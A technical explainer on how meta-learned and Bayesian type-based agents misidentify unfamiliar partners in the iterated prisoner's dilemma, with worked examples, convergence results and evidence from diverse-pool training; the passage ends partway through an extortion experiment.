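# How meta-learned agents mistake unfamiliar partners for familiar ones

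## The game, the agent and what makes a partner unfamiliar

A meta-learned agent is a machine-learning system that adapts to a new partner from the history of their play, without changing its weights. It learns to do this by training with a large pool of partners, getting more reward when its response suits its current partner. Misidentification occurs when the agent meets a partner from outside that pool and treats it as one of the familiar kinds. The harm depends on the game. In some games one strategy works well against nearly everyone, but in the iterated prisoner's dilemma the right move against one partner can be badly wrong against another.

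### The iterated prisoner's dilemma

Two players choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or defect, see what the other did, and choose again. The player whose behaviour is in question is the focal agent, and the other is its partner, or co-player. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, use games of 100 rounds with these payoffs, the focal agent's first:

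| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Focal agent cooperates** | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
| **Focal agent defects** | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

In a single round, defection gives a higher payoff whatever the partner does: 2 rather than 1 against a cooperator, and 0 rather than −1 against a defector. Mutual defection is therefore the only Nash equilibrium, the only outcome from which neither player can gain by changing its own choice alone, although both would do better by cooperating. Repeating the game can change which choice is best, because a partner can base its next move on the last one.

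Tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round, then copies the other player's previous move. Grim reciprocation cooperates until the other player defects, then defects for the rest of the game. Unconditional defection and unconditional cooperation ignore the other player's moves. The focal agent's totals over 100 rounds against these four partners are as follows.

| Partner | Focal agent always cooperates | Focal agent always defects |
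|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 100 | 2 |
| Grim reciprocation | 100 | 2 |
| Unconditional defection | −100 | 0 |
| Unconditional cooperation | 100 | 200 |

The best response to a partner is the policy that earns the focal agent the most points against it. The agent should defect against a partner that always defects, and cooperate with either reciprocator until the last round, when defecting adds 1 point and the partner can't punish it. An agent that mistakes a reciprocator for a defector gives up 98 points out of 100, and one that makes the opposite mistake and never corrects it loses 100.

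Identifying the partner can also lower the agent's score. Tit-for-tat and grim reciprocation behave identically as long as the focal agent cooperates, so the agent can distinguish them only by defecting. If it defects once early on against tit-for-tat and then returns to cooperation, it loses one point, because it earns 2 and then −1 instead of 1 and 1. Against grim reciprocation, defecting in the first round limits the agent to 2 points for the whole game.

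### Adapting without retraining

Ordinary reinforcement learning adjusts a network's weights so as to raise its reward in one task. Meta-reinforcement learning puts a distribution of tasks in place of the single task. Duan and colleagues and Wang and colleagues described a version with recurrent networks for single agents in 2016, and Charakorn, Manoonpong and Dilokthanakul (2021), in *Learning to Cooperate with Unseen Agent via Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, carried it over to games by treating each partner as a task. Training looks for the weights θ that maximise

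E over p ~ P of [ Σₜ γᵗ Rₜ ]

where P is the pool of partners, p is the partner for one episode, Rₜ is the reward at step t, and γ is a discount on later rewards. The agent plays a whole episode with one partner, then meets another.

The input contains no label for the partner. At the start of an episode, the network's memory is blank. After each round, the network receives what happened, usually including its own last action and the reward, updates its internal state, and produces the next action. The weights stay fixed after training, but behaviour still changes as the internal state changes, which is called in-context adaptation. A transformer can do the same by attending to the recorded history instead of compressing it into a running state. To respond well to two histories that call for different responses, either kind of network must represent them differently. The memory of play therefore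 functions like a belief about the partner, though the network need not contain an explicit list of partners and their probabilities.

Charakorn and colleagues showed how much an agent's score with unfamiliar partners depends on feedback during play. In one of their games, two players each pull one of five levers and score a point when they pull the same one. No player may reuse a lever until it has used all five. Each partner repeats a fixed order, which gives 120 possible partners. The researchers used 60 for training and held out the other 60 for testing. A network that received its own last action and last reward among its inputs averaged 35.03 out of a possible 50 points with held-out partners, and its chance of scoring rose during the episode. Versions that did not receive the reward did worse than random pulling, which would average 10. The same pattern appeared in a second game, where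 a listener had to work out a speaker's private vocabulary.

Weis and colleagues found similar adaptation in the prisoner's dilemma. A recurrent network trained only against simple fixed partners shifted within an episode to the best response against each of several strategies.

### The explicit method: types and posteriors

Before researchers trained networks to adapt in this way, they wrote the reasoning by hand. This work belongs mostly to ad hoc teamwork, which *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research* (Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues, 2022) defines as the problem of building agents that cooperate with new teammates without prior coordination. Researchers in this field usually assume that all the agents share an objective and that any private goals do not conflict with it. That assumption does not hold in the prisoner's dilemma, so a wrong guess about a partner can lead to exploitation as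 well as poor coordination.

The basic unit of the method is the type, a complete rule of behaviour that a partner might follow. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy (2015), in *A Game-Theoretic Model and Best-Response Learning Method for Ad Hoc Coordination*, describe a type as a "programme" which takes the history so far and returns a probability for each possible action. Their algorithm, Harsanyi-Bellman Ad Hoc Coordination (HBA), starts from a list of types that a user supplies. It gives each type a prior probability, and after some history H it computes the posterior, the probability of each type in the light of the play:

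Pr(θ | H) = L(H | θ) P(θ) / Σ L(H | θ′) P(θ′)

Here P(θ) is the prior and L(H | θ) is the likelihood, which is the product of the probabilities that type θ assigns to each action the partner took. The denominator sums over exactly the types on the list.

Suppose the list has two types. As long as the focal agent cooperates, a friendly type cooperates with probability 0.9 in each round and a hostile type with probability 0.1. If the two types are equally likely at first, one cooperative move by the partner raises the probability that it is friendly to 90 per cent, and a second raises it to about 99 per cent.

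The agent must then turn the posterior into an action. It can respond to the most likely type alone, or it can weigh every type by its probability and choose the action that earns most on average, as HBA does. The difference in score can be large. Suppose that at the start of a 100-round game, an agent gives a 40 per cent chance to grim reciprocation and 60 per cent to unconditional defection. If it responds only to the most likely type, it defects throughout and earns an expected 0.8 points. If it instead cooperates once and then copies its partner, it earns 100 against the reciprocator and −1 against the defector, an expected 39.4. In this game, cooperating first is better than always defecting whenever the chance of a reciprocator exceeds 1 in 99.

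PLASTIC, the best-known alternative to HBA, builds its list from experience. The thesis *Making friends on the fly* describes two versions. PLASTIC-Model learns models of earlier teammates and uses those models to plan, while PLASTIC-Policy learns a policy for playing with each earlier team and selects among these policies during the new interaction. Mirsky and colleagues explain that PLASTIC-Policy scores a candidate team by finding the stored situation closest to the present one, then measuring the difference between what followed it and what has just happened.

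Both methods have done well with partners that weren't designed to fit the list. Barrett, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2016), in *Making Friends on the Fly*, tested PLASTIC with more than 40 unknown teams on one task and 7 on another. Independent developers had written the teammates without trying to make them alike, but PLASTIC still found similarities it could use. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy had 186 visitors to a science exhibition play a 20-round prisoner's dilemma, with somewhat different payoffs, against HBA and against a rival algorithm that learned from the frequency of past actions. The two algorithms earned about the same, but in over 28 per cent of games HBA and the visitor both cooperated in at least half of the last ten rounds, which never happened with the rival.

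HBA had only five types for those visitors: unconditional cooperation, tit-for-tat, a two-round variant of it and two probabilistic rules. None was unconditional defection, so a visitor who defected in every round could only have shifted probability towards whichever of the five came closest.

Type-based methods depend entirely on the assumption, described by Mirsky and colleagues, that a new teammate behaves as one of the listed types specifies. Lists also tend to have gaps for practical reasons. In *Reasoning about Hypothetical Agent Behaviours and their Parameters*, Albrecht and Stone point out that a type with an adjustable parameter must be listed once for each setting, which soon makes the list unwieldy. *Learning to Cooperate with Completely Unknown Teammates* (2022) says that library-based algorithms, including PLASTIC-Policy, fail to adapt efficiently when a team is very different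 from everything in the library. This need not contradict the results of Barrett and colleagues. Many different people created their teams, but all for the same tasks, and competent attempts at the same task may resemble each other without any coordination.

### Rare partners and impossible ones

A meta-learned agent has no written list, but its training support serves a similar purpose. This is the set of partner policies that the training process could have produced, and an out-of-distribution partner has a policy outside that set. Weis and colleagues, for example, use fixed partners whose choice depends only on the previous round, alongside partners that learn. A held-out partner may still resemble the training partners. In the lever game, all 120 partners repeat an order of five levers, so the 60 that Charakorn and colleagues kept for testing were new partners of a familiar kind.

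An explicit method treats a rare type very differently from an absent one. If the friendly type in the earlier example with friendly and hostile types starts with a prior of 1 in 1,000, four cooperative moves in a row raise its probability to about 87 per cent. With a prior of zero, its probability stays at zero whatever the evidence, because each update multiplies the current probability by some factor.

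*Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours* (Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy, 2015) extends a 1993 result by Kalai and Lehrer. It shows that an agent's predictions of future play eventually become arbitrarily accurate if the partner keeps to one type, that type is on the agent's list, and every listed type has a positive prior. Even then, the agent may never learn which type it faces. In the paper's example, two types both answer cooperation with cooperation, but after a defection one switches to permanent defection with probability 0.1 and the other with probability 0.5. Once the partner has switched, it will always defect whichever type it is, so further play can't help the agent tell them apart.

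Kalai and Lehrer's result depends on a condition called absolute continuity, which requires the agent's beliefs to give a positive probability to anything that can really happen. The condition concerns events in the game, which can cause confusion because a partner's policy can be missing from the list while every move it makes remains possible. For example, a type that cooperates nine times in ten could defect 40 times in a row, with a probability of 1 in 10⁴⁰. The formula still returns valid probabilities for the listed policies, but the partner's real policy is not among those policies.

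The boundary is less clear for a trained network. A partner that appeared once in a hundred thousand episodes is inside the training support, but it may have had almost no effect on the weights. The training objective does not determine what the network should do with a partner that could never have appeared. The network will still produce an action, and whether that action is sensible depends on how the network generalises from its training partners.

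### Three ways of being unfamiliar

**A fixed policy outside the pool.** The simplest case is a partner that follows a fixed rule that was not included in training. For example, an agent whose fixed training partners all looked back one round might meet tit-for-two-tats, which defects only after two defections in a row. If the agent mistakes this partner for tit-for-tat and cooperates throughout, it earns 100 points. It could have earned 150 by defecting every other round, but it could not have discovered this by cooperating.

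**A policy that changes during the episode.** A partner may defect for 30 rounds and then begin to reciprocate. "Defect for 30 rounds, then play tit-for-tat" is itself a complete rule, and Albrecht and colleagues allow types that learn or change. The change causes trouble when the agent's list of types includes each part of the rule but not the whole sequence. In one of their examples, a partner switches at random between two types, one that always plays A and one that always plays B. Once both actions have appeared, each type has given zero probability to an action the partner took, so both likelihoods are zero and the posterior is undefined. To fix this, Albrecht and Ramamoorthy added up the evidence instead of multiplying it and gave recent moves more weight. In a simulated foraging task where the partner changed type every 10 to 20 steps, this version of HBA did as well as one that always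 knew the current type, though every type the partner used was on the list.

Past experience can similarly slow a trained network's adaptation. When Charakorn and colleagues swapped partners in the middle of an episode, their agent adapted to the new partners, but in the speaker-listener game it did so more slowly than it had to its first partner. They suggest that the network had learned to treat its blank starting memory as the sign of a new partner, and a swap mid-episode does not clear the memory.

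**A partner may itself be learning.** Its behaviour then changes in response to what the focal agent does, so the focal agent's guess affects the behaviour it sees next. In another of Albrecht and Ramamoorthy's foraging experiments, some partners were learning algorithms, but HBA's list of types contained only fixed rules. HBA often assigned a high posterior probability to a fixed rule when the partner was a learner. It still outperformed the three algorithms it was compared with, partly because the learners had ended up behaving much like the rules on the list. An agent that infers the wrong type can still do well if the best response to that type is also a good response to its actual partner.

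Partners that learn can also do harm. Weis and colleagues froze an agent that had trained only against fixed partners, then trained a new agent against it. The new agent learned to extort the frozen one, exploiting its readiness to adapt to get it to cooperate on unequal terms. The frozen agent may not have misread its partner, because giving in to an extortioner can be the best available response. But its training had included no partner that was learning to take advantage of it.

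In the prisoner's dilemma, the errors that lower the agent's payoff take two forms. In persistent defection, the agent has settled on treating its partner as a defector and keeps defecting after the partner has become willing to cooperate. In continued trust, the agent has settled on treating its partner as a reciprocator and keeps cooperating with what is actually a new kind of defector that only resembled a reciprocator.

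## How an agent becomes certain of a wrong type

An agent can fall into persistent defection or trust even when it applies Bayes' rule correctly. If the partner's real policy is not on the agent's list of types, the agent still divides all the probability among the listed types, and after enough rounds it usually assigns nearly all of it to one. In *Utilising Policy Types for Effective Ad Hoc Coordination in Multiagent Systems*, Albrecht (2015) describes this way of reasoning to lay readers as "pigeon-holing".

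### Bayes' rule as running odds

With two types on the list, the odds between them are easier to follow than the separate probabilities. Dividing the formula for one type by the formula for the other cancels the shared denominator. Taking logarithms then turns the product of likelihoods into a sum:

log [Pr(R | H) / Pr(D | H)] = log [P(R) / P(D)] + Σₜ log [π_R(aₜ | Hₜ) / π_D(aₜ | Hₜ)]

R and D are the two types, aₜ is the partner's move in round t, and π_R(aₜ | Hₜ) is the probability that type R gives to that move after the play so far. Each round adds one term to the log odds of R against D. The term is positive if the move was more probable under R, negative if it was more probable under D, and zero if it was equally probable under both. The term depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities, so a move that is very unlikely under both types can leave the odds unchanged.

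Let R be a reciprocator that opens with cooperation with probability 0.9 and then copies the agent's previous move with probability 0.9. Let D be a defector that cooperates with probability 0.1 in every round. The agent starts by considering R and D equally likely.

| Agent's previous move | Partner's move | Probability under reciprocator | Probability under defector | Effect on the odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
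| Cooperate, or no previous move | Cooperate | 0.9 | 0.1 | 9 times higher for reciprocator |
| Cooperate, or no previous move | Defect | 0.1 | 0.9 | 9 times higher for defector |
| Defect | Cooperate | 0.1 | 0.1 | None |
| Defect | Defect | 0.9 | 0.9 | None |

After the opening round, the agent can learn only from moves that follow its own cooperation.

In the prisoner's dilemma used here, cooperating always lowers the agent's score for that round by 1 point, and the partner's cooperation always raises it by 2. Cooperating with the reciprocator raises the chance that it cooperates in the next round from 0.1 to 0.9, which adds 1.6 points to the agent's score on average. The agent should therefore cooperate with the reciprocator in every round except the last and always defect against the defector.

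### Example A: trusting a partner that ignores the agent

Suppose the partner defects at random in 40 per cent of rounds, whatever the agent does. In 50 typical rounds, the partner cooperates 30 times and defects 20 times. If the agent cooperates throughout, the 30 cooperative moves each multiply the odds for "reciprocator" by 9, and the 20 defections each divide them by 9. The odds for "reciprocator" end up at 9¹⁰, or about 3.5 billion, to 1.

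The agent keeps cooperating and earns an average of 0.2 points a round, gaining 1 point in 60% of rounds and losing 1 point in the other 40%. Defecting would earn an average of 1.2 points a round because this partner never retaliates. Over 100 rounds, the agent earns an average of 20 points instead of 120.

The reciprocator type fits this partner badly. If the agent always cooperated, a real reciprocator would defect about 5 times in 50 rounds, and the chance that it would defect 20 times or more is about 1 in 40 million. The defector type fits even worse, since a real defector would cooperate about 5 times and this partner cooperated 30 times. Posterior beliefs only show how well each type fits relative to the others, and Albrecht and colleagues warn that "they are no measure of truth". An agent needs a separate test of whether its favoured type fits the partner well.

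Noisier types would slow the process without changing its direction. If the probabilities were 0.8 and 0.2 instead of 0.9 and 0.1, the same 50 rounds would give odds of 4¹⁰, which is still about a million to 1.

### Belief settles on the nearest type

Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, studied the general case in which the model may not contain the truth. He found that, under certain conditions, the posterior eventually concentrates on a particular set of parameter values. This set contains only the true value if the model is correct, but it may contain several values if the model is wrong, and the posterior need not converge to any one of them. Berk (1970), in *Consistency a Posteriori*, gave conditions under which the posterior converges to a single point even if the model is wrong.

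Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, state where the probability goes. It gathers near the members of the model with the smallest Kullback-Leibler divergence from the truth. For a true distribution q over the partner's moves and a type's distribution p, the divergence is

KL(q ‖ p) = Σₐ q(a) log [q(a) / p(a)]

The Kullback-Leibler divergence measures how much better the partner's true distribution predicts the partner's actions than a type does, averaged per round on a logarithmic scale. The nearest type is the one whose predictions are least bad on average. It may still differ from the partner in every way that matters for choosing a response.

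In Example A, using natural logarithms, the divergence from the partner's behaviour is 0.31 for the reciprocator and 0.75 for the defector. The log-odds in favour of the reciprocator grow on average by the difference, 0.44 a round, which multiplies the odds by about 1.55. The agent's confidence in the reciprocator rises without limit as the game goes on, although that type never fits the partner any better.

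Kleijn and van der Vaart's result applies to independent observations from one fixed distribution. Example A meets that condition while the agent keeps cooperating, because each type's prediction then stays the same from round to round.

If a partner chooses its moves by tossing a fair coin, its behaviour is equally far from both types while the agent cooperates, so the log-odds wander without drifting towards either type. After 50 rounds, the odds are exactly even in only about 11 per cent of games. In the rest, the agent favours one type by at least 81 to 1. If the agent cooperated forever, it would keep swinging between near-certainty of one type and near-certainty of the other.

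Established beliefs are also slow to change because the agent sums the evidence, giving early rounds the same weight as late ones, so 50 cooperative moves take 50 defections to cancel. Suppose a partner cooperates for 50 rounds and then always defects. In a 100-round game, the agent still favours "reciprocator" by 9 to 1 after round 99. By then it has kept cooperating and lost 49 of the 50 points it earned in the first half. It could have lost less if its prior had allowed for the partner changing strategy.

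### Example B: defecting after the partner has become cooperative

In Example A, the agent keeps receiving evidence but draws the wrong conclusion from it. Persistent defection can also arise when an agent stops receiving evidence because it defects.

Suppose the partner defects in rounds 1 to 3, cooperates unconditionally in rounds 4 to 13, and from round 14 copies the agent's previous move. The agent considers the same two partner types. It multiplies the probability that it faces a reciprocator by what it could gain from one over the rest of the game, and cooperates if the result is more than the 1 point it loses by cooperating.

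| Rounds | Agent | Partner | Agent's points | Odds for "defector" afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cooperates | Defects | −1 | 9 to 1 |
| 2 | Cooperates | Defects | −1 | 81 to 1 |
| 3 | Defects | Defects | 0 | 729 to 1 |
| 4 to 13 | Defects | Cooperates | 20 | 729 to 1 |
| 14 to 100 | Defects | Defects | 0 | 729 to 1 |

Against a reciprocator, steady cooperation earns 0.8 points a round and steady defection earns 0.2, so finding one is worth about 0.6 points for every remaining round. Before round 2, the probability that the partner is a reciprocator is 1 in 10 and the possible gain is about 59 points, so trying cooperation again is worth up to 5.9 points and the agent cooperates. Before round 3, the probability has fallen to 1 in 82. Another try is then worth at most about 0.7 points, even if it would settle whether the partner is a reciprocator, and the agent stops cooperating.

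The partner's defection in round 3 still counts as evidence, since it follows the agent's cooperation in round 2. Under both types, a partner cooperates with probability 0.1 after the agent defects, so each of the ten cooperative moves in rounds 4 to 13 leaves the odds unchanged. Ten such moves in a row have a probability of 1 in 10 billion under either type, but the posterior depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities, which is 1.

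The agent earns 18 points in all. If it had returned the partner's cooperation from round 5 onwards, it would have earned 96.

The agent begins to lose 1 point a round in round 14, when the partner's cooperation starts to depend on the agent's. From round 4 to round 13 the partner cooperates unconditionally, so a selfish agent is right to defect. It earns 2 points a round instead of 1, and only the partner loses out. Persistent defection therefore hurts only the partner unless the partner's cooperation is conditional. An agent with full knowledge of the partner's rule would have defected from round 3 to round 12, cooperated from round 13 to round 99 and defected in round 100, for a total of 105.

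Frozen evidence can even help the agent. If the partner in Example A happens to defect often early on, the odds may reach 729 to 1 for "defector", and an agent using the rule above will then defect for the rest of the game. This happens in roughly three games in ten, since the chance that the odds ever fall three steps below their starting point is (0.4/0.6)³. The agent has again misidentified its partner, but it now earns 1.2 points a round because the best response to a defector is also the best response to this partner.

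### Beliefs that shape their own evidence

The type nearest to a partner can depend on what the agent does. While the agent cooperates with the partner in Example A, the reciprocator is nearer. Once the agent defects, the two types make identical predictions, so they are equally far from the partner. Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto (2019) study learners in this position in *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models*. In each period, the learner acts, observes a consequence and updates a model that may be wrong. They note that the learner's actions sometimes never settle, which makes its long-run beliefs harder to describe than a passive observer's.

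Planning ahead does not always solve the problem of frozen evidence. The type-based algorithm HBA works out how each action would affect its later beliefs, so it can give up points now for information that will help it later. Albrecht and colleagues explain that this makes deliberate exploration unnecessary in principle, but only if the partner's true type is on the list. In Example B, the agent values information correctly for a world that contains only its two types. Neither type ever becomes more cooperative on its own, so the agent calculates that trying again later has no extra value.

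Early beliefs can have lasting effects even when the list of types is complete. Albrecht and colleagues compared ten ways of setting HBA's prior across 78 two-player games with two actions per player. HBA received ten types, always including the other player's true type, and often identified it within three to five rounds. The prior still changed HBA's long-term payoffs in many cases because it influenced the opening moves, which shaped how the other player behaved afterwards. Sufficiently deep planning reduced the effect because HBA could then recover from a bad start, but planning only somewhat further ahead sometimes made the effect larger.

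### What convergence theorems require of the prior

Kalai and Lehrer's theorem assumes absolute continuity, which economists often call a "grain of truth" in the prior. The condition applies even to events that take infinitely many rounds.

Example A shows why it matters that the condition covers endless play. The agent's beliefs give a positive probability to every finite sequence of moves the partner could make. But if the game never ended and the agent always cooperated, the partner's rate of cooperation would approach 60 per cent with probability 1. A reciprocator's rate would approach 90 per cent and a defector's 10 per cent. The agent's beliefs therefore give zero probability to a long-run rate of 60 per cent, and the theorem does not apply.

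Some errors would remain even if the condition were met, because the theorem covers only predictions along the actual path of play. From round 14 of Example B, the agent expects the partner to defect with probability 0.9, and the partner defects every time. The agent's forecasts are nearly right, but it is wrong about what would happen if it cooperated, which it never does. Game theorists call a situation a self-confirming equilibrium when each player responds optimally to beliefs that nothing it observes contradicts. Albrecht and colleagues cite work showing that learning can lead to such a situation without reaching a Nash equilibrium.

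John Nachbar identified a difficulty with this condition. He showed that in certain games, players who hold beliefs about each other's strategies cannot both predict correctly and play optimally given those beliefs. When each player optimises in every possible situation, it tailors its strategy to its beliefs about the other, and the resulting strategies often fall outside the range that the players considered possible. Even a long and carefully chosen list may therefore leave out a partner that is also an optimising learner.

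In *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, Kang (2026) proves that language models that reason about their opponents in infinitely repeated games eventually play close to a Nash equilibrium of the rest of the game, without special training for the purpose. In the proof, each agent draws a single hypothesis about its opponent from its posterior and plays a best response to it, rather than weighing all its hypotheses together.

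The proof does not cover partners whose strategies are missing from the agent's hypotheses. It assumes Kalai and Lehrer's grain of truth, which Kang describes as a requirement on the range of behaviour possible under the language model. For agents that sample hypotheses, Kang also assumes that the agent chooses from a finite menu of strategies, which includes the opponent's true strategy with positive initial probability. The posterior must also settle on the true strategy or on others that would leave the agent with the same decision from then on. To avoid Nachbar's difficulty, Kang follows a 2022 result by Thomas Norman, in which players need to predict and respond well only along the path of play. Like Norman's, Kang's approach excludes one class of games.

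Kang's simulations use Qwen 3.5-27B, an open language model, playing against copies of itself in five repeated games. The menus contain deterministic strategies, so a single unexpected move rules one out. Kang also left out strategies that the agents could not tell apart from the intended one. The menus are therefore a fair test of the theorem, but Kang designed them to meet its assumptions. If an opponent followed an unlisted rule, its moves could rule out every strategy on such a menu.

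Kang includes a bound on the loss from acting on one sampled hypothesis. With payoffs scaled between 0 and 1, the loss is at most the probability that two independent draws from the posterior differ. At the odds of 729 to 1 in Example B, that probability is about 0.3 per cent. But this loss is calculated from the agent's own beliefs, so an agent can be within 0.3 per cent of optimal by this measure and still lose most of the available points. Sampling does occasionally test the agent's belief by accident, since the agent would draw "reciprocator" about once every 730 rounds.

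Convergence to a Nash equilibrium would not guarantee cooperation either. Mutual defection in every round is an equilibrium of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, so two agents that always defect would satisfy the theorem's conclusion.

### When a wrong list traps the agent

An agent can sometimes do well even when its list of types is wrong. Albrecht and colleagues looked for the point at which a wrong list prevents the agent from doing well, using tasks that end when the players reach a goal. They compared an agent that always knows the other players' types with one that relies on its own list.

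In their example, a partner alternates between left and right, starting with left. The agent's task is to choose the same action as the partner at the same moment. Its list has two types, one that always goes right and one that repeats the sequence left, right, right. Each type predicts the partner's moves correctly only about half the time, yet the agent always completes the task by the second step. The partner's first move rules out the type that always goes right, and the remaining type correctly predicts that the partner's second move will be right.

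If the list instead contains only one type, which alternates between right and left starting with right, the agent expects right when the partner goes left, and left when the partner goes right. It chooses the opposite of the partner's action at every step, yet always expects the next step to succeed. Albrecht and colleagues call such a list a critical type space. It can lead the agent into a set of unfinished states that it never leaves, even though in each state some action has a real chance of finishing the task and the agent believes that it does.

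The prisoner's dilemma has no finishing state, so the definition does not apply to it directly, but Example B has a similar structure because the agent's beliefs lead it to choose actions that keep it in the same situation. In the left-right task, the agent stays trapped because it has no other type to switch to, even though the partner contradicts its prediction at every step. In Example B, another type is available, but the agent's own defection prevents it from gathering evidence for that type.

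If a list is not critical, Albrecht and colleagues prove several guarantees under further conditions. For example, if an agent that knew the true types would be certain to finish the task, the agent with the guessed list will finish too, provided that it moves only into states that the better-informed agent might also have entered. Their strongest result is that if the two agents move between equivalent situations with the same probabilities, they have the same chance of finishing within any given number of steps. The guessed types may then be false in many details, as long as the errors do not change the course of the task. They suggest that a list can also avoid the trap if it includes a method that learns the partner's behaviour during play.

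### Types that group different partners together

The examples so far treat a type as one exact rule. When a system learns its types from data, each type is usually a cluster of partners that behave similarly, and the system trains one response for the whole cluster. The agent may choose the right cluster and still respond badly to its current partner.

This problem arises in a simple form when partners in the same cluster call for different responses. Suppose half of a cluster play tit-for-tat and half always cooperate. Over 100 rounds, always cooperating earns 100 points against either partner, while always defecting earns 2 against tit-for-tat and 200 against a partner who always cooperates, for an average of 101. If these were the only two responses available, training on the average would favour constant defection by one point, even though it would earn 2 points instead of 100 against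 half the cluster.

*Controlling Type Confounding in Ad Hoc Teamwork with Instance-wise Teammate Feedback Rectification* (Xing, Gu and colleagues, 2023) describes a less obvious problem, in which the trained response can be worse for every member of the cluster. Its example is a pet boarding shop that treats "cat" as a type and tries two policies for looking after cats. The numbers are counts of owners who gave positive feedback.

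| | First policy | Second policy |
|---|---|---|
| All cats | 600 of 1,000 (60%) | 500 of 1,000 (50%) |
| One age group | 75 of 250 (30%) | 300 of 750 (40%) |
| The other age group | 525 of 750 (70%) | 200 of 250 (80%) |

The first policy looks better for cats as a whole, but the second is better for both kittens and adult cats. This is Simpson's paradox. The shop happened to try the first policy mostly on the age group that was easier to please, so the overall figures reflect both the quality of the policy and the choice of cats.

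Xing and colleagues argue that the same thing can happen while an agent trains. The partners it meets influence both the policy it develops and the rewards it receives, which creates a misleading association between policy and reward. They call the problem type confounding. Neither collecting more data in the same way nor using a more sophisticated method of representing types removes it. Instead, they reweight the training data so that each partner counts according to its share of the type, rather than how often the agent met it while using a particular policy. In the shop, the two age groups are equally common, so they get equal weight. This gives the first policy 50 per cent and the second 60 per cent, which restores the correct order.

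The analysis covers tasks in which all players share a reward. In the prisoner's dilemma the players' interests conflict, so the effect could differ in size, but the statistical argument does not depend on shared rewards. If an agent mostly defects when it meets forgiving partners and mostly cooperates when it meets unforgiving ones, it could overrate defection against a cluster that contains both.

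### From Bayes' rule to a trained network

These results all describe agents that compute a posterior, which a meta-learned agent need not do. If its training has succeeded, it should still behave roughly like a Bayesian agent whose prior is the training pool, because no other use of the history earns more reward on average. Kang cites theoretical and experimental work in which language models carry out exact or approximate Bayesian inference from the text they are given. This evidence comes from repeated, stationary settings. Kang also cites experiments in which language models' choices did not match the probabilities they had stated, so a model could state a correct belief and still act unsuitably.

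The approximation depends on which histories occurred in training. Suppose a network was trained for 10 million episodes against only the reciprocator and the defector from Examples A and B. Those episodes would probably never include a reciprocator defecting 20 times in 50 rounds of steady cooperation by the agent, or either type cooperating ten times in a row while the agent defected. Bayes' rule gives a definite answer in both cases, but training would have done almost nothing to make the network reproduce it.

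The network might add up the evidence as the formula does and make the same mistakes. It might instead have learned a cruder rule, such as treating recent cooperation as a sign of a cooperative partner. That rule would have worked well enough in training, and in Example B it could lead the agent back to cooperation where exact Bayesian reasoning would not. Or the network might respond to a strange history with behaviour that suits none of its training partners. Only experiments can show which of these a trained network does.

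## The case for training against more kinds of partner

In Examples A and B, the agent reasons correctly from a list that leaves out its actual partner. The most direct remedy is to add that partner to the list, which for a trained network means adding similar partners to the training pool. On this view, misidentification results from gaps in the pool, and can be prevented by finding and filling them.

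Adding even one type with a very small prior can help. Suppose the agent in Example A considers a third type, which cooperates with probability 0.6 whatever the agent does. The agent gives this type a prior of 1 in 1,000 and splits the rest equally between the reciprocator and the defector, so the reciprocator starts out about 500 times as probable as the new type. Because the new type describes the partner exactly, its log odds against the reciprocator rise by an average of 0.31 each round while the agent cooperates, and the two become equally probable after about 20 typical rounds. The agent can then start defecting and recover most of the 100 points it lost in the original example.

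With wider training, the designer also doesn't have to write rules for judging a partner or responding to an unfamiliar one, because the network learns to do both from its training partners. Charakorn and colleagues describe this as moving the engineering effort from designing the agent's behaviour to generating partners and choosing a training method.

### Cooperation from a mixed pool

Weis and colleagues provide the main recent evidence for this approach. Earlier researchers got self-interested agents to cooperate by building in assumptions about how a partner learns, or by dividing agents into fast learners and slower ones that watched them. Weis and colleagues asked whether training against a varied pool of partners could replace both methods.

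Each learning agent played half its episodes against another learning agent and half against a memory-one partner, whose choice depends only on the previous round. A memory-one partner has five probabilities of cooperating, one for the opening round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. The researchers drew each uniformly between 0 and 1. The learning agents used a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a common kind of recurrent network, and received no label for the partner.

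The researchers tried two learning algorithms. Advantage actor-critic (A2C) is a standard method that makes an action more likely when it turns out better than expected. Predictive Policy Improvement (PPI), which they introduced, trains a network to predict the whole course of a game, including the agent's own moves. Before each move, the agent uses the network to simulate the next 15 rounds and estimate what each action would earn. It then chooses action a after history h with probability

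π(a | h) ∝ p(a | h) · exp(β Q̂(h, a))

Here p is the probability that the network predicts for the agent's own action, Q̂ is the estimated reward, and β sets how strongly the estimate shifts the choice. The network first trains on 200,000 games between random memory-one players. In each of 30 later phases, the agent plays 20,000 new games with the improved policy, and the researchers retrain the network from scratch on all the games collected so far.

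With both algorithms, the learning agents came to cooperate with each other, in results averaged over ten random seeds. Agents that trained only against another learning agent fell into mutual defection. Agents that trained in the mixed pool also fell into mutual defection if they were told the partner's identity at the start of each episode, either as the five probabilities of a memory-one partner or as a signal that the partner was another learner.

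Weis and colleagues explain why labels prevented cooperation. An agent without labels has to adapt during the game, which lets its partner influence it. An agent with labels can keep a separate policy for other learners and follow it whatever they do. Partway through training, agents in the unlabelled pool tried to extort other learners early in an episode and cooperated more later on. They mostly defected against memory-one partners that did not respond like tit-for-tat.

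These results show that a varied pool can teach agents to infer their partner from play. They are weaker evidence that this works with unfamiliar partners, because the agents that cooperated had trained in the same kind of pool. Uniform sampling also produces few players close to some important strategies. The chance that a player's five probabilities all fall within 0.1 of tit-for-tat's is 1 in 100,000, so the 200,000 initial two-player games would include only about four such players.

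### A newcomer trained against a frozen agent

In their extortion experiment, Weis and colleagues tested an agent against a partner from outside its training pool. They froze an agent that had learned from memory-one partners and trained a new agent only against it. The new agent scored about 0.9 points a round with PPI and about 1.25 with A2C, compared with 1 for mutual cooperation.

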